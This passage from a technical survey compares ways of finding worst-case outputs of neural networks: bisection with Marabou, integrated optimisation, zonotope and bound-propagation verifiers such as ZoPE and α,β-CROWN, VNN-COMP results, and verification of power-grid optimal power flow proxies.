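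The margins on the two output sets are small, at 6 and 15 problems. Most of MarabouOpt's lead comes from the ACAS Xu perturbation problems, and preprocessing may explain much of it. Strong and colleagues report that MarabouOpt took about 900 seconds on many of these problems because the search finished quickly after preprocessing. If MarabouBin, with half the time limit, spent about 450 seconds preprocessing each query, nine queries would take 4,050 seconds before any searching. MarabouBin averaged 4,103 seconds on the problems it solved. This rough calculation suggests that MarabouOpt won here largely because it preprocessed only once. A better bisection tool could save some of that time by reusing bounds, since bounds proved for a large region also hold in any smaller region inside it.

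Between them, the three tools solved 522 of the 785 problems. MIPVerify alone solved 86 of these, MarabouOpt alone 36 and MarabouBin alone 3. All three solved 315.

MIPVerify solved the most problems, but no tool was best on every set of problems. MIPVerify solved every taxi problem, in 17.5 seconds on average, while MarabouOpt failed on 54 of them. MarabouOpt solved 36 more of the ACAS Xu perturbation problems than MIPVerify. It also proved that 12 problems had no solution, compared with 6 for MIPVerify. An engineer with two processors would benefit from running both, since together they solved 519 of the 522 problems that at least one tool solved. The 263 problems that no tool solved were all on the ACAS Xu or MNIST networks, none of which has more than 800 ReLUs.

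### Why the run times mislead

Strong and colleagues also give each tool's total run time, but only for the problems it solved, so the totals cover different sets of problems and can't be compared directly. On the ACAS Xu output problems, MIPVerify took 1,169 seconds for the 90 it solved and MarabouOpt took 61,864 seconds for its 97. MarabouOpt's total is about 50 times larger, but some 50,000 seconds of it could come from the seven extra problems, if each ran close to the two-hour limit.

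On MNIST, MarabouOpt averaged 944 seconds per solved problem and MarabouBin averaged 1,838, but MarabouBin solved twice as many problems. The extra problems were probably harder, which raised its average.

One fairer measure is to charge two hours for every unsolved problem. This gives the following totals, in hours:

| Problems | MIPVerify | MarabouBin | MarabouOpt |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST perturbation | 306 | 357 | 376 |
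| ACAS Xu perturbation | 257 | 344 | 165 |
| TinyTaxiNet output | 1 | 126 | 110 |
| ACAS Xu output | 180 | 226 | 183 |

The order matches the solved counts except on the ACAS Xu output problems, where MIPVerify and MarabouOpt are now almost level. MIPVerify solved fewer of these problems but was very fast on those it solved. A problem-by-problem plot from Strong and colleagues shows a cluster of output problems that MIPVerify finished in under 300 seconds and that took MarabouOpt up to 3,000.

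Penalising failures still doesn't show how close each tool came to solving a query. A bisection that timed out with an interval of 0.0002 counts as a complete failure, as does a mixed-integer run with a gap of 1%. Both would give an engineer a usable answer, whereas MarabouOpt returns only a timeout.

### Why bisection may have won on MNIST

Strong and colleagues were surprised that bisection was sometimes faster on the perturbation problems, and left the reason for further investigation. Bisection is probably faster in these cases because each query covers a smaller region, in which more ReLUs are stable. This is an inference from how the tools work, and nobody has measured it in this experiment.

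A first-layer ReLU might have an input of 0.3 for the original image, and that input might move by up to 0.5 when every pixel can change by 0.05. The input ranges from −0.2 to 0.8, so the ReLU is unstable. MarabouBin's first query uses a radius of 0.025, which lets the input move by only 0.25. The input stays between 0.05 and 0.55, so the ReLU is always active and the query has one fewer ReLU to split on. MarabouOpt preprocesses the whole region out to 0.05, so it has to treat the ReLU as unstable.

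The saving is larger when the nearest failure is close. For one MNIST image, Strong and colleagues found a minimum perturbation of about 0.001. A bisection search for it would query radii of 0.025, 0.0125, 0.00625 and so on, and each query can stop at the first counterexample. It would need proofs only for radii of about 0.001 or less, where few ReLUs are likely to be unstable. For another image the minimum was 0.048, so bisection would have to prove safety almost out to the edge of the region and would gain very little. If this explanation is right, the MNIST problems that only bisection solved should mostly have small minimum perturbations.

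The results on the four sets fit this explanation. In an output problem, bisection changes the threshold but not the input region, so it gets no such benefit, and integrated search did better on both output sets. The three problems that only MarabouBin solved were all perturbation problems. In the ACAS Xu perturbation problems, a smaller radius narrows the range of only one of the five inputs, while in MNIST it narrows the range of all 784 pixels. The MNIST networks are also much deeper, and loose bounds get looser with every layer.

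MarabouBin had another advantage because it could stop within 0.0001 of the answer, while MarabouOpt had to find the exact optimum. But that was true on all four sets, so it doesn't explain why the MNIST results were different.

Work on quantised networks, which compute with whole numbers, gives some independent support. *QVIP* (2022) describes a tool that encodes such a network as an integer program, with a 0/1 variable for each value a unit can output, so a six-bit unit needs 64 variables. Interval arithmetic can rule out values that a unit never takes within a given radius, but on 100 MNIST images it ruled out fewer as the radius grew.

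The same work also tried both ways of finding the largest safe radius. Making the radius the objective of the integer program worked only on small networks in preliminary tests, so the final tool uses bisection. The likely cause is again the region, because the solver cannot discard values that occur only at large radii when the radius is left open. Bisection did better here with the same solver and encoding, but quantised networks have far more 0/1 variables per unit than ReLU networks, so a small region is likely to help them more.

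If small regions are the reason, an integrated optimiser could have the same advantage. Once it finds a failure at distance 0.01, it can ignore everything further away and recompute tighter bounds within that radius. In Strong and colleagues' method, the search uses the incumbent only to drop branches. Running an attack before the preprocessing would shrink the region from the start, as it did for the toy network.

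### One verifier on one processor, in 2021

Strong and colleagues converted only one verifier, Marabou, into an optimiser. Its linear programs use a loose relaxation, and its preprocessing took up most of the time in many runs. Bisection repeats the preprocessing, so it might do better with a verifier that preprocesses quickly.

The bisection baseline was also simple. It used a single processor, so it could not run queries in parallel as Bosman and colleagues later did, and it started every query from scratch. Elsaleh and colleagues later reused conflicts between Marabou's queries. They recorded about 107 conflicts per image, but these closed a branch or fixed a ReLU's phase only about 8 times, so there may be room for better reuse. They did not test an integrated optimiser.

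All the tools have changed since then. Marabou gained DeepPoly, a method of computing tighter bounds, after Strong and colleagues had finished their runs. By the time of *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024), it also had a specialised convex optimisation procedure. Anyone who runs Marabou inside a bisection loop gets such improvements without extra work, but MarabouOpt is a separate branch of the code, so somebody has to port each improvement to it.

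MIPVerify's lead in 2021 is also weak evidence about current verifiers. *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models for Power Systems* (2023) compared α,β-CROWN with Gurobi on a network for a power grid with 300 connection points. α,β-CROWN was about seven times faster where a violation was easy to find. On the hardest problem, it finished within 18 seconds, while Gurobi had not finished after an hour. These were yes-or-no checks, though, and finding a maximum would have taken more work.

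Engineers who want a maximum from α,β-CROWN still use bisection. Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) write in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* that the verifier cannot compute the largest violation directly, so they run it inside a binary search. If a query times out, they move the lower end of the interval up to the midpoint, as though the verifier had found a violation. The search can then continue, but only the upper end of the interval is still a proved bound.

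### Later comparisons

Strong and colleagues tested one ReLU verifier both inside a bisection loop and as an integrated optimiser, and no later study appears to have repeated that test. The closest is *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, 2024), which compared Marabou, used with bisection, to a mixed-integer optimiser.

Their problem covers all possible images instead of the neighbourhood of one image. They look for the lowest confidence level such that a given kind of change, such as a black square over part of the image, cannot alter the label of any image classified with at least that confidence. Their tool, VHAGaR, extends MIPVerify and solves this as a single optimisation problem. Each tool had three hours per problem.

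The average gap between the proved lower and upper bounds was 1.9 for VHAGaR and 154.7 for Marabou, and VHAGaR was 130.6 times faster. Marabou was much worse at proving upper bounds than at finding counterexamples. On a network of 100 ReLUs, with a black square of 9 by 9 pixels in the middle of the image, VHAGaR computed an answer of 72% of the highest confidence the network can reach in less than a minute. Marabou found failures up to 64%, but its upper bound was 152%, which rules nothing out because no image can have a confidence above 100%. Marabou's average upper bound was over 100% for every network and type of change in the main results.

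Optimisation does far better than bisection here, but much of the gain comes from two other features of VHAGaR. It runs an attack first to get a good incumbent, and it adds constraints that link the units' values for the original image to those for the changed one. In a separate test, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen removed both features and found that the full tool was 78.6 times faster than the plain mixed-integer program.

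They also run all three methods on one example, where the question is whether a black square of 3 by 3 pixels can turn a 2 into a 3. After three hours, the gap was 0 for VHAGaR, 10.1 for the plain program and 86.6 for Marabou with bisection. The plain program is the fairer comparison for bisection, and it still did much better. But it ran on Gurobi, so the example compares solvers as well as search methods.

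## Splitting the input region and bounding each piece quickly

MarabouOpt and the MIP solvers described so far split on ReLUs and solve a linear program for each part. Another approach is to split the input region into smaller regions and compute a quick bound on each one. These bounds are often looser than an LP's, but they take so little time that the search can process many more pieces. This works very well for networks with few inputs. The best current verifiers use a related way of computing bounds that runs on graphics processors.

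### The toy network in three pieces

If we cut the toy network's region, [−1, 1], at 0 and then cut the right half at 0.5, every ReLU is stable on every piece, so the network is a single affine function on each.

| Piece | f(x) | Upper bound from plain intervals | Upper bound that tracks x |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, 0] | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| [0, 0.5] | 2x | 1 | 1 |
| [0.5, 1] | 1.5 − x | 2 | 1 |

Plain interval arithmetic fails on the last piece. The first unit's output a lies between 0.5 and 1 and the second's output b between 0 and 0.5, which gives 2a − 3b an upper bound of 2·1 − 3·0 = 2. The expression never reaches this bound, because a is 1 only at x = 1 and b is 0 only at x = 0.5. A method that writes both outputs in terms of x can simplify the expression to 2x − 3(x − 0.5) = 1.5 − x and get the exact maximum of 1.

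The interval bound also approaches the maximum as the pieces shrink, but slowly. On a piece of width w that starts at 0.5, the bound is 1 + 2w, so bringing it within 0.0001 of the maximum takes another 14 halvings, while the other method needs no more.

The search is ordinary branch and bound on a queue of pieces. At each step it takes the piece with the highest bound, cuts it in two, bounds both halves, and runs the network on an input from each half in case this improves the incumbent.

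### Zonotopes

Strong, Katz and colleagues (2021), in *ZoPE*, built an optimiser of this kind. It tracks the dependence on the input with zonotopes. A zonotope is the set of all points

c + Ge, with every coordinate of e between −1 and 1.

The vector c is the zonotope's centre, and the columns of the matrix G are its generators. A box is a simple zonotope with one generator for each dimension.

An affine layer maps a zonotope exactly to another zonotope, with centre Wc + b and generators WG. A stable ReLU also causes no error. For an unstable ReLU whose input x ranges from l to u, ZoPE uses a method from an earlier verifier, DeepZ. The graph of the ReLU lies between two parallel lines, y = λx below and y = λ(x − l) above, where λ = u/(u − l). The zonotope follows the line halfway between them and gains one new generator, of length −λl/2, to cover the distance to either line.

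Take the piece [0, 1] of the toy network, where only the second unit is unstable:

- The input is x = 0.5 + 0.5e₁.
- The first unit is active, so a = 0.5 + 0.5e₁.
- The second unit's input, 0.5e₁, ranges from −0.5 to 0.5. The slope λ is therefore 0.5, and b = 0.125 + 0.25e₁ + 0.125e₂.
- The output is 2a − 3b = 0.625 + 0.25e₁ − 0.375e₂.

The two terms in e₁ mostly cancel. The output is largest when e₁ = 1 and e₂ = −1, which gives an upper bound of 1.25. The true maximum is 1, and plain intervals give an upper bound of 2.

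No LP solver is needed for that last step. Suppose the aim is to minimise a linear function a·y + b over a zonotope of outputs, where a and b are now the objective's coefficients. Substituting y = c + Ge gives

a·y + b = a·c + b + (Gᵀa)·e.

Each coordinate of e can be chosen separately. Setting it to −1 where the matching entry of Gᵀa is positive and to +1 where it is negative makes the sum as small as possible, so

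minimum = a·c + b − ‖Gᵀa‖₁,

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values of the entries. Strong and colleagues print a plus sign in front of the last term, which gives the maximum. This is probably only a misprint. A program that used it as a lower bound would usually put that bound above values the network really reaches, and would stop almost immediately with a wrong answer.

### ZoPE on the toy network and on real ones

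ZoPE cuts a box in half along its longest side and tests only the centre of each piece. On the whole region [−1, 1], the zonotope bound for the toy network is 1.625, and the centre, x = 0, gives an incumbent of 0. After the first cut, the bound is 0 on [−1, 0] and 1.25 on [0, 1]. The centre of the second piece, x = 0.5, raises the incumbent to 1. After the second cut, no piece has a bound above 1, so the search ends.

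The gap closes completely here because the peak is at a point that repeated halving reaches. If the peak were at 0.3, no centre would land on it, and the gap would shrink but never reach zero. Like bisection, ZoPE therefore needs a tolerance, which was 0.0001 in most of the experiments.

Strong and colleagues call their solver "eager" because it spends little time on each bound before it splits again. They tried using gradients to choose test points and cuts, but neither helped much. Most of the gap came from the looseness of the bound, which a better test point can't reduce.

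They first compared ZoPE with the verifiers Marabou, nnenum and ERAN on four ACAS Xu properties, with each tool limited to one processor core. On property 1, ZoPE was about 25 times faster than the next best tool. To prove this property, ZoPE only has to maximise one linear function, so every bound comes from the formula above. For the other three properties, it had to solve an LP at some of the steps, and its speed was only competitive with the other tools. These were yes-or-no questions, so the experiment did not compare ZoPE with MarabouOpt or any other optimiser.

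A second experiment did measure optimisation. The network combined an image generator with a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft. It had four inputs: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading, and two numbers that vary other features of the image. The task was to find the largest control effort in each of 25 input regions. The baseline divided the position and heading ranges into a grid, used zonotopes to bound every network unit over each cell, and then solved a MIP for that cell.

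| Method | Total time for 25 problems |
|---|---|
| MIP on a 3 × 3 grid | 3,728 s |
| MIP on a 5 × 5 grid | 1,171 s |
| MIP on a 10 × 10 grid | 1,610 s |
| MIP on a 15 × 15 grid | 2,473 s |
| ZoPE | 13.5 s |

ZoPE was 87 times faster than the best grid. Both methods start from the same zonotope bounds, so the speedup comes mainly from the later steps. The grid's resolution is a compromise between solving a few hard MIPs and many easy ones, while ZoPE solves no MIPs and splits finely only where the bound is still too high. Strong and colleagues built the grid baseline themselves, modelled on an existing verifier, so a well-tuned MIP tool might have come closer to ZoPE's speed.

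### The largest difference between two networks

Engineers often replace a large network with a smaller one trained to imitate it, and need to know how far apart the two can be on the same input. ZoPE can find the largest difference. On each piece of the input region, it propagates a zonotope through both networks and encloses each output zonotope in a box. If the boxes have centres c₁ and c₂ and half-widths r₁ and r₂, then no input in the piece can make coordinate i of the two outputs differ by more than

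|c₁ᵢ − c₂ᵢ| + r₁ᵢ + r₂ᵢ.

The norm of the vector of these numbers is an upper bound on the distance between the outputs.

Suppose we compress the toy network by deleting its second unit, which leaves g(x) = 2·max(0, x). The two networks agree up to x = 0.5, and then their difference grows to 1.5 at x = 1. On [0.5, 1], f lies between 0.5 and 1 and g between 1 and 2, so the bound on their difference is 1.5, which is exact. On [0, 0.5], both outputs lie between 0 and 1, so the bound is 1, although the networks are identical there. This bound is loose because boxing each output separately ignores that both networks receive the same x. Smaller pieces have smaller boxes, so the search still converges, but it has to keep cutting in places where the networks barely differ. In this example, luck spares it that work on [0, 0.5]. After the search cuts [0.5, 1] in half, it finds a difference of 1.125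 at the centre of [0.75, 1], which exceeds the bound of 1 on [0, 0.5], so it can discard that piece.

Strong and colleagues applied this to an image generator with four layers of 256 ReLUs and a compressed version with two layers of 128. They mapped the largest difference between the two networks over the aircraft's possible positions and headings, and suggested retraining the smaller network where the difference is greatest.

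### Why high input dimension defeats it

Cutting the range of every input in half once produces 2^d pieces for d inputs. That is 32 pieces for the five inputs of ACAS Xu and about 3 × 10³⁸ for the 128 pixels of a TinyTaxiNet image, even though each pixel's range is only halved. Strong and colleagues expected ZoPE to scale poorly for this reason, and they also name the network's depth and width as obstacles.

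One way to avoid the problem is to put an image generator in front of the controller, as in the second experiment, so that four inputs replace 128 pixels. The answer then covers only images that the generator can produce, which excludes, for example, a photograph taken through a smudged lens.

ZoPE can also allow for small arbitrary errors in the pixels, but cutting the generator's inputs into smaller pieces does not shrink these errors, so the bound eventually stops improving. Strong and colleagues propose solving the controller's part exactly at every step, for instance with a MIP, and they expect the running time to grow quickly with the size of the errors.

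### Linear bound propagation

The other way to get quick bounds is to work backwards from the output, replacing each ReLU with a straight line above or below it until only a linear function of the input remains. Its maximum over a box is easy to find, because the sign of each input's coefficient determines which end of that input's range to use.

In the toy network, f = 2a − 3b. For an upper bound on f, we need a line above a and a line below b, because b has a negative coefficient. Over [−1, 1], the line above a is the triangle's sloping edge, (x + 1)/2. The line below b can be α(x − 0.5) for any slope α from 0 to 1, since all of these lines stay below the ReLU. Substituting both gives

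f(x) ≤ (1 − 3α)x + 1 + 1.5α.

Every α in this range gives a correct bound, but some bounds are much tighter than others. The maximum over [−1, 1] is 2 for α = 0 and 4.5 for α = 1. For α = 1/3, the x terms cancel and the bound is 1.5, the same as the LP over the triangles gave. A few steps of gradient descent on α find this bound without an LP solver. On [0, 1], α = 2/3 gives a bound of 1, so an optimiser that tunes α finishes the toy problem after one cut. ZoPE needs two because a zonotope's upper and lower lines must be parallel, while the lines used here need not be.

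The same substitution works through any number of layers, but it requires a range for every unit's input. The simple method that gives the tightest ranges is to rerun the whole procedure with each unit in turn as the output.

### What β adds

α,β-CROWN is named after α and a second set of adjustable numbers, β, which matter when the search splits on ReLUs instead of cutting the input region. Such a split adds a condition that the box doesn't express. In the toy network, the branch where the second unit is inactive has b = 0, so f = 2a ≤ x + 1. Over [−1, 1], this bound is largest at x = 1, where it equals 2. But x = 1 is outside the branch, because the second unit is inactive only when x ≤ 0.5.

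*Beta-CROWN* (2021) showed how to use the condition without an LP. Add β(0.5 − x) to the bound, with β ≥ 0. Inside the branch this term is never negative, so the bound stays correct for every such β:

f(x) ≤ x + 1 + β(0.5 − x).

With β = 1, the bound falls from 2 to 1.5, which is again what an LP would give. The verifier tunes the α's and β's together, and it can stop at any time with a valid bound.

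α,β-CROWN can split on either inputs or ReLUs, so it isn't limited to networks with few inputs. For input splits, it has a better rule than cutting the longest side. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes this rule, which multiplies the width of each side by the size of that input's coefficient in the linear bound and cuts the side with the largest product. This avoids cutting a wide side that barely affects the output.

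This approach suits graphics processors (GPUs), which can bound tens of thousands of pieces at once because every piece goes through the same matrix products with different numbers. LP solvers are much harder to run in parallel because they take a long series of steps that differ from one problem to the next. Li and colleagues compare the time for one bound to that of a backward pass in ordinary training.

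In a typical run on a control problem, α,β-CROWN first attacks the network in search of a counterexample. If it finds none, it computes one bound over the whole region. It starts branch and bound only if this bound doesn't prove the property.

### How far current verifiers reach

In the latest VNN-COMP, held in July 2026, α,β-CROWN came first again. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report these results for the main track, which had 24 benchmarks and 3,373 problems:

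| Tool | Score (out of 2,400) | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 |
| SuperSimple (9th) | 665.3 | 1,551 |

The field has grown quickly. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 16 benchmarks in the main track, and there were 13 tools in 2026. One new tool, Vibecheck, combines bound propagation on a GPU with zonotopes and mixed-integer programs (MIPs). Its developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

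SuperSimple is a deliberately minimal baseline that runs an attack and then computes bounds without splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, compared with 1,182 for α,β-CROWN, but proved only 544 properties, compared with 1,982. Simple methods therefore already find most of the failures. The advanced methods help mainly with proofs, which is encouraging for optimisation because it depends on them.

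The networks range from a few hundred parameters to 138 million, and the largest is an image classifier with about 150,000 inputs. As with MIPVerify, a network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. One benchmark uses six convolutional networks for small colour images. Its designers chose the problems after running α,β-CROWN on them, and included 18 that it had failed to settle within 1,000 seconds.

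None of this measures optimisation directly, because a tool gets 10 points for a correct verdict, loses 150 for an incorrect one, and gets nothing for a timeout, however tight its bounds were.

### Making bound propagation optimise

Bound propagation needs the same change as Marabou's search did. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *GEAR* that the value of the incumbent replaces the fixed threshold, and the solver has to find the incumbent and keep improving it.

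α,β-CROWN now does this itself. In 2025, Giraud and colleagues still had to run it inside a binary search to find a maximum. The tutorial by Li and colleagues shows a single command that minimises a chosen output over a box and returns the best value found, together with the input that produces it. To maximise, the user minimises the negative. The value returned is an incumbent, not a certified bound. MathWorks, whose MATLAB software includes an interface to the verifier, notes in its documentation that β-CROWN can return exact output bounds for ReLU networks, but that this can take a lot of memory and time.

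*E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) closes the gap between bound and incumbent from both sides, using β-CROWN for the bound and a nonlinear solver to look for better incumbents. For the solver, E-Globe writes each ReLU's input as p − q and its output as p, where neither p nor q is negative and their product is zero. This describes the ReLU exactly, so any solution is a real run of the network, up to a tiny numerical tolerance. The solver finds only local optima, but in tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10 these were markedly better than the results of a standard attack. E-Globe splits on ReLUs and by default stops once the sign of the optimum is clear, but users can have it continue until it returns an interval of a chosen width around the optimum.

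The minimum adversarial perturbation needs one more change, because it has a constraint on the output. Suppose we want the smallest x in [0, 0.5] for which the toy network's output is at least 0.8. If the bound considers only the distance, it is 0 on any piece that contains 0, no matter how many times we cut. GEAR deals with this by adding a multiple of the constraint to the objective, in much the same way as β. Here f(x) = 2x, and 0.8 − 2x is at most zero for every failing input, so for any λ ≥ 0

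x ≥ x + λ(0.8 − 2x).

With λ = 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.4 for every x, which is the exact answer.

Zhou and colleagues tested GEAR on 505 general nonlinear programs, not on neural networks. With a limit of 180 seconds per problem, GEAR solved 421 and Gurobi solved 401. GEAR's bound on each box is looser than an LP's, but it bounds many more boxes in the same time. They report that this helps on highly nonlinear problems with few or moderately many variables, and helps less on large structured ones.

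### Robot planning, without the proof

A similar problem arises in robot planning, where a neural network predicts how objects will move when the robot pushes them, and the planner searches for the sequence of pushes with the lowest total cost. *BAB-ND* (Shen, Yu and colleagues, 2024) adapts α,β-CROWN to find that sequence. The network predicts one step at a time, so evaluating a 20-step plan means running it 20 times in a row. By the end, ordinary bound propagation gives bounds too loose to rule out any part of the search space.

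Their remedy gives up soundness. BaB-ND stops the backward propagation partway and estimates the ranges of the units there from sampled inputs instead of proving them. In the toy network, if it sampled 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 from the piece [0, 0.5], it would estimate that the first unit's output never exceeds 0.4, and so that f stays below 0.8. With an incumbent of 0.9, the search would then discard a piece that contains the true maximum. Shen and colleagues accept this because they use the bounds only to decide where to search. The search still returns a real plan with a correct predicted objective value, but it doesn't prove that no better plan exists.

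In return, BaB-ND handles much larger problems. Shen and colleagues compared it with a MIP planner on 36 combinations of network size and plan length, using a simplified objective. Within 300 seconds, the MIP planner found the optimum for six, a worse solution for three, and no solution for the other 27. BaB-ND handled plans of 20 steps and a network of more than 500,000 parameters. On the six problems with a known optimum, it matched the MIP planner to four decimal places, but so did MPPI and the cross-entropy method, which simply sample many plans and refine the best.

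The differences appear on harder problems. These are the average costs of plans for pushing a T-shaped object past obstacles, where lower is better:

| Network parameters, steps | Gradient descent | MPPI | Cross-entropy | BaB-ND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 134,200, 15 steps | 57.3 | 47.4 | 47.0 | 46.0 |
| 134,200, 20 steps | 64.5 | 53.7 | 47.6 | 46.2 |
| 530,200, 15 steps | 54.7 | 45.1 | 43.8 | 41.6 |
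| 530,200, 20 steps | 60.3 | 45.6 | 38.9 | 34.7 |

BaB-ND beat the cross-entropy method by 11% on the largest problem. Without the obstacles, its lead there shrank to about 1%.

It's less clear how much of this comes from the bounds. BaB-ND samples with the cross-entropy method, so it would probably do well even with poor bounds. When Shen and colleagues disabled the bounding by replacing every lower bound with zero, the average cost rose only slightly on a pushing task, from 32.0 to 32.3, and more on an object-sorting task, from 31.0 to 33.6.

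## The largest constraint violation of networks used in power grids

Grid operators use a calculation called optimal power flow to decide how much each generator should produce. It finds the cheapest set of generator outputs, or dispatch, that meets demand and keeps every generator and transmission line within its limits. Planning studies repeat it for thousands of demand scenarios, so researchers train neural networks to predict the answer much faster than a solver can compute it. A predicted dispatch can break a limit, though, and an operator needs to know by how much.

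The calculation has two common versions. The DC version holds voltage magnitudes constant, which makes the problem a linear program. The AC version keeps the nonlinear physics and is much harder to solve. Researchers give the size of a grid in buses, the points where lines, generators and loads connect.

### The worst violation as output optimisation

Take a grid with two generators. The first costs $10 per MWh and can produce up to 80 MW. The second costs $30 per MWh and can produce up to 50 MW. Demand d lies between 60 and 100 MW. The cheapest dispatch runs the first generator at d or 80 MW, whichever is smaller, and covers the rest with the second. Suppose a trained network sets the first generator to

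g(d) = d − 1.5·max(0, d − 82)

and leaves the remainder to the second. The worst violation of the first generator's limit is the maximum of g(d) − 80 over the demand range. It is 2 MW, at d = 82.

A real grid has hundreds of limits, but each violation has the same form. In the DC version, the flow on a line is a fixed linear function of generation and demand, so a line's overload is also easy to write down. The objective is the largest of these violations, which a MIP can select with a few extra 0/1 variables.

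Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, solved this problem for seven grids. Their networks had three layers of 50 ReLUs, and each load could vary independently between 60% and 100% of its maximum. They trained five networks per grid and compared the proved worst case with the largest violation among all 100,000 training and test samples. These are the averages over the five networks, in MW:

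| Buses | Maximum demand | Generator limits: worst sampled | Generator limits: worst proved | Line limits: worst sampled | Line limits: worst proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 315 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 30 | 283 | 1.7 | 3.6 | 0.6 | 3.1 |
| 39 | 6,254 | 51.9 | 270.6 | 37.2 | 120.0 |
| 57 | 1,251 | 4.2 | 23.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 118 | 4,242 | 149.4 | 997.8 | 15.6 | 510.8 |
| 162 | 7,239 | 228.0 | 1,563.3 | 180.0 | 974.1 |
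| 300 | 23,526 | 474.5 | 3,658.5 | 692.7 | 3,449.3 |

On the 118-bus grid, the worst generator violation is almost a quarter of the maximum demand, although the average over test samples is only 8 MW. On the 57-bus grid, the proof shows that no demand in the range causes a line overload.

Sampling came close to the worst case only on the 9-bus grid, which has three loads. The worst inputs lie at the edge of the demand range, and random samples rarely put many loads near the edge at once. If a bad case needs 20 particular loads to be in the top tenth of their ranges, a random sample has about one chance in 10²⁰ of producing it.

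The MIPs were fairly easy to solve. On a laptop, tightening the bounds took an average of 3.4 minutes and the optimisation 1.4 minutes, and the optimality gap closed in every case.

However, Venzke and colleagues weakened their proofs by fixing any ReLU that was always active, or always inactive, on the sampled data. This removed the 0/1 variables of more than half the units, but nobody had proved that those units stay in one state over the whole range. The proofs don't cover an input that switches one of them, and the edge of the range, where samples are scarce, is a likely place to find one.

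### Why distance from the optimum is harder

An operator may also want to know how far a prediction can be from the best dispatch. In the two-generator grid, the network sets the first generator to 73 MW when demand is 100 MW. The optimum is 80 MW, so the prediction is 7 MW too low and costs $140 an hour more. When demand is 82 MW, where the violation is largest, the network's dispatch is $40 an hour cheaper than the optimum, but only because it breaks the limit.

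This example is easy because a formula gives the optimum. In a larger grid, finding the optimum at each demand requires solving a separate linear program, so maximising the distance to the optimum is a bilevel problem, an optimisation with another optimisation inside it.

Venzke and colleagues replaced the inner problem with its optimality conditions. A dispatch is optimal exactly when it respects every limit and the limits can be given prices that satisfy certain linear equations, with a price of zero on any limit the dispatch doesn't reach. In the two-generator grid, the price on the first generator's limit is zero when demand is below 80 MW and $20 per MWh when it is above, which is the saving from one more unit of cheap capacity. Each limit needs another 0/1 variable to encode the rule that either the dispatch reaches the limit or its price is zero.

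These extra variables slow the solver down. The distance and cost problems took 25.6 minutes in total on the 118-bus grid, and the solver did not finish within three hours on the 162-bus and 300-bus grids. On the 118-bus grid, the largest distance in the sampled data was 35% of a generator's operating range, while the proved worst case was 266%. A distance above 100% means that the prediction lies outside the generator's range. The worst excess cost on that grid was only 1.6% of the cost at full load, but this matters little when the dispatch may be impossible.

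### The compact formulation

For excess cost, the optimality conditions turn out to be unnecessary. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Optimality Verification for Optimization Proxies*, solve

maximise (cost of the network's dispatch) − (cost of y),

where y can be any dispatch that satisfies the constraints at the chosen demand. If y were not the cheapest such dispatch, swapping in a cheaper one would raise the objective, so the original solution could not have been the maximum. At a demand of 100 MW, the network's dispatch costs $1,540 an hour. Choosing 80 and 20 MW for y costs $1,400 and gives the correct gap of $140. Choosing 70 and 30 MW costs $1,600 and gives −$60, so it can't be the maximum.

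The argument works because the objective subtracts the cost of y. It would fail if the objective measured distance in megawatts. At a demand of 60 MW, the network correctly sets the first generator to 60 MW, but y could set it to 10 MW and produce a false distance of 50 MW.

The method also requires the network's dispatch to be feasible. Chen and colleagues add layers that keep each generator's output within its range and make total generation equal demand, and they encode these layers in the MIP. Line limits are soft, so an overload adds a penalty to the cost.

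On the 300-bus grid, the compact version needs 325 binary variables, compared with 861 for the bilevel version. In these tests, total demand could rise or fall by a set percentage, and each load could vary independently by a further 5%.

| Buses | Range of total demand | Bilevel version | Compact version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 118 | ±20% | 77 s | 59 s |
| 300 | ±1% | 299 s | 166 s |
| 300 | ±2% | 1,303 s | 421 s |
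| 300 | ±5% | 17,585 s | 10,508 s |
| 300 | ±10% | over 6 hours | over 6 hours |
| 1,354 | ±0% | over 6 hours | over 6 hours |

This speedup of up to threefold is useful, but it doesn't change which problems are solvable. Large gaps remain between the incumbent and the proved bound. At ±20% on the 300-bus grid, the compact version's incumbent was $0.58 million and its bound was $9.29 million. On the 1,354-bus grid, the figures were $0.36 million and $236 million.

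The incumbents were also poor. On the 300-bus grid, the solver's incumbent for the ±20% range was $583,000, which is worse than the already known maximum of about $651,000 for the ±5% range, even though the ±20% range includes every demand in the ±5% range.

On the 1,354-bus grid, a gradient attack took about a minute to find larger gaps than the solver had found in six hours. However, the attack isn't reliable: on the 300-bus grid, it came within 0.4% of the maximum at ±1% but fell 12% short at ±5%.

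### Bounds from graphics processors on larger grids

Verifiers that run on graphics processors offer a way to improve the bound. They expect an ordinary network with a simple output condition, so the first task is to express "the worst of many limits" in that form. *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models for Power Systems* does this with the identity

min(x, y) = x − max(0, x − y).

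The smallest of the 68 margins between generator outputs and their limits can be computed with 67 extra ReLUs, by taking the minimum of two values at a time. One query to α,β-CROWN can then check every generator at once. On the 300-bus grid, with each load varying by up to 25% in either direction, some demand still exceeded a limit when the limits were raised by 10%, but none did when they were raised by 20%. The largest violation is therefore between 10% and 20% above the original limit.

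*Scalable Exact Verification of Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Optimal Power Flow* (2024) studies networks that solve the DC version, combining a verifier of this kind with faster ways of finding a good incumbent. The networks' worst-case performance was often orders of magnitude worse than their average.

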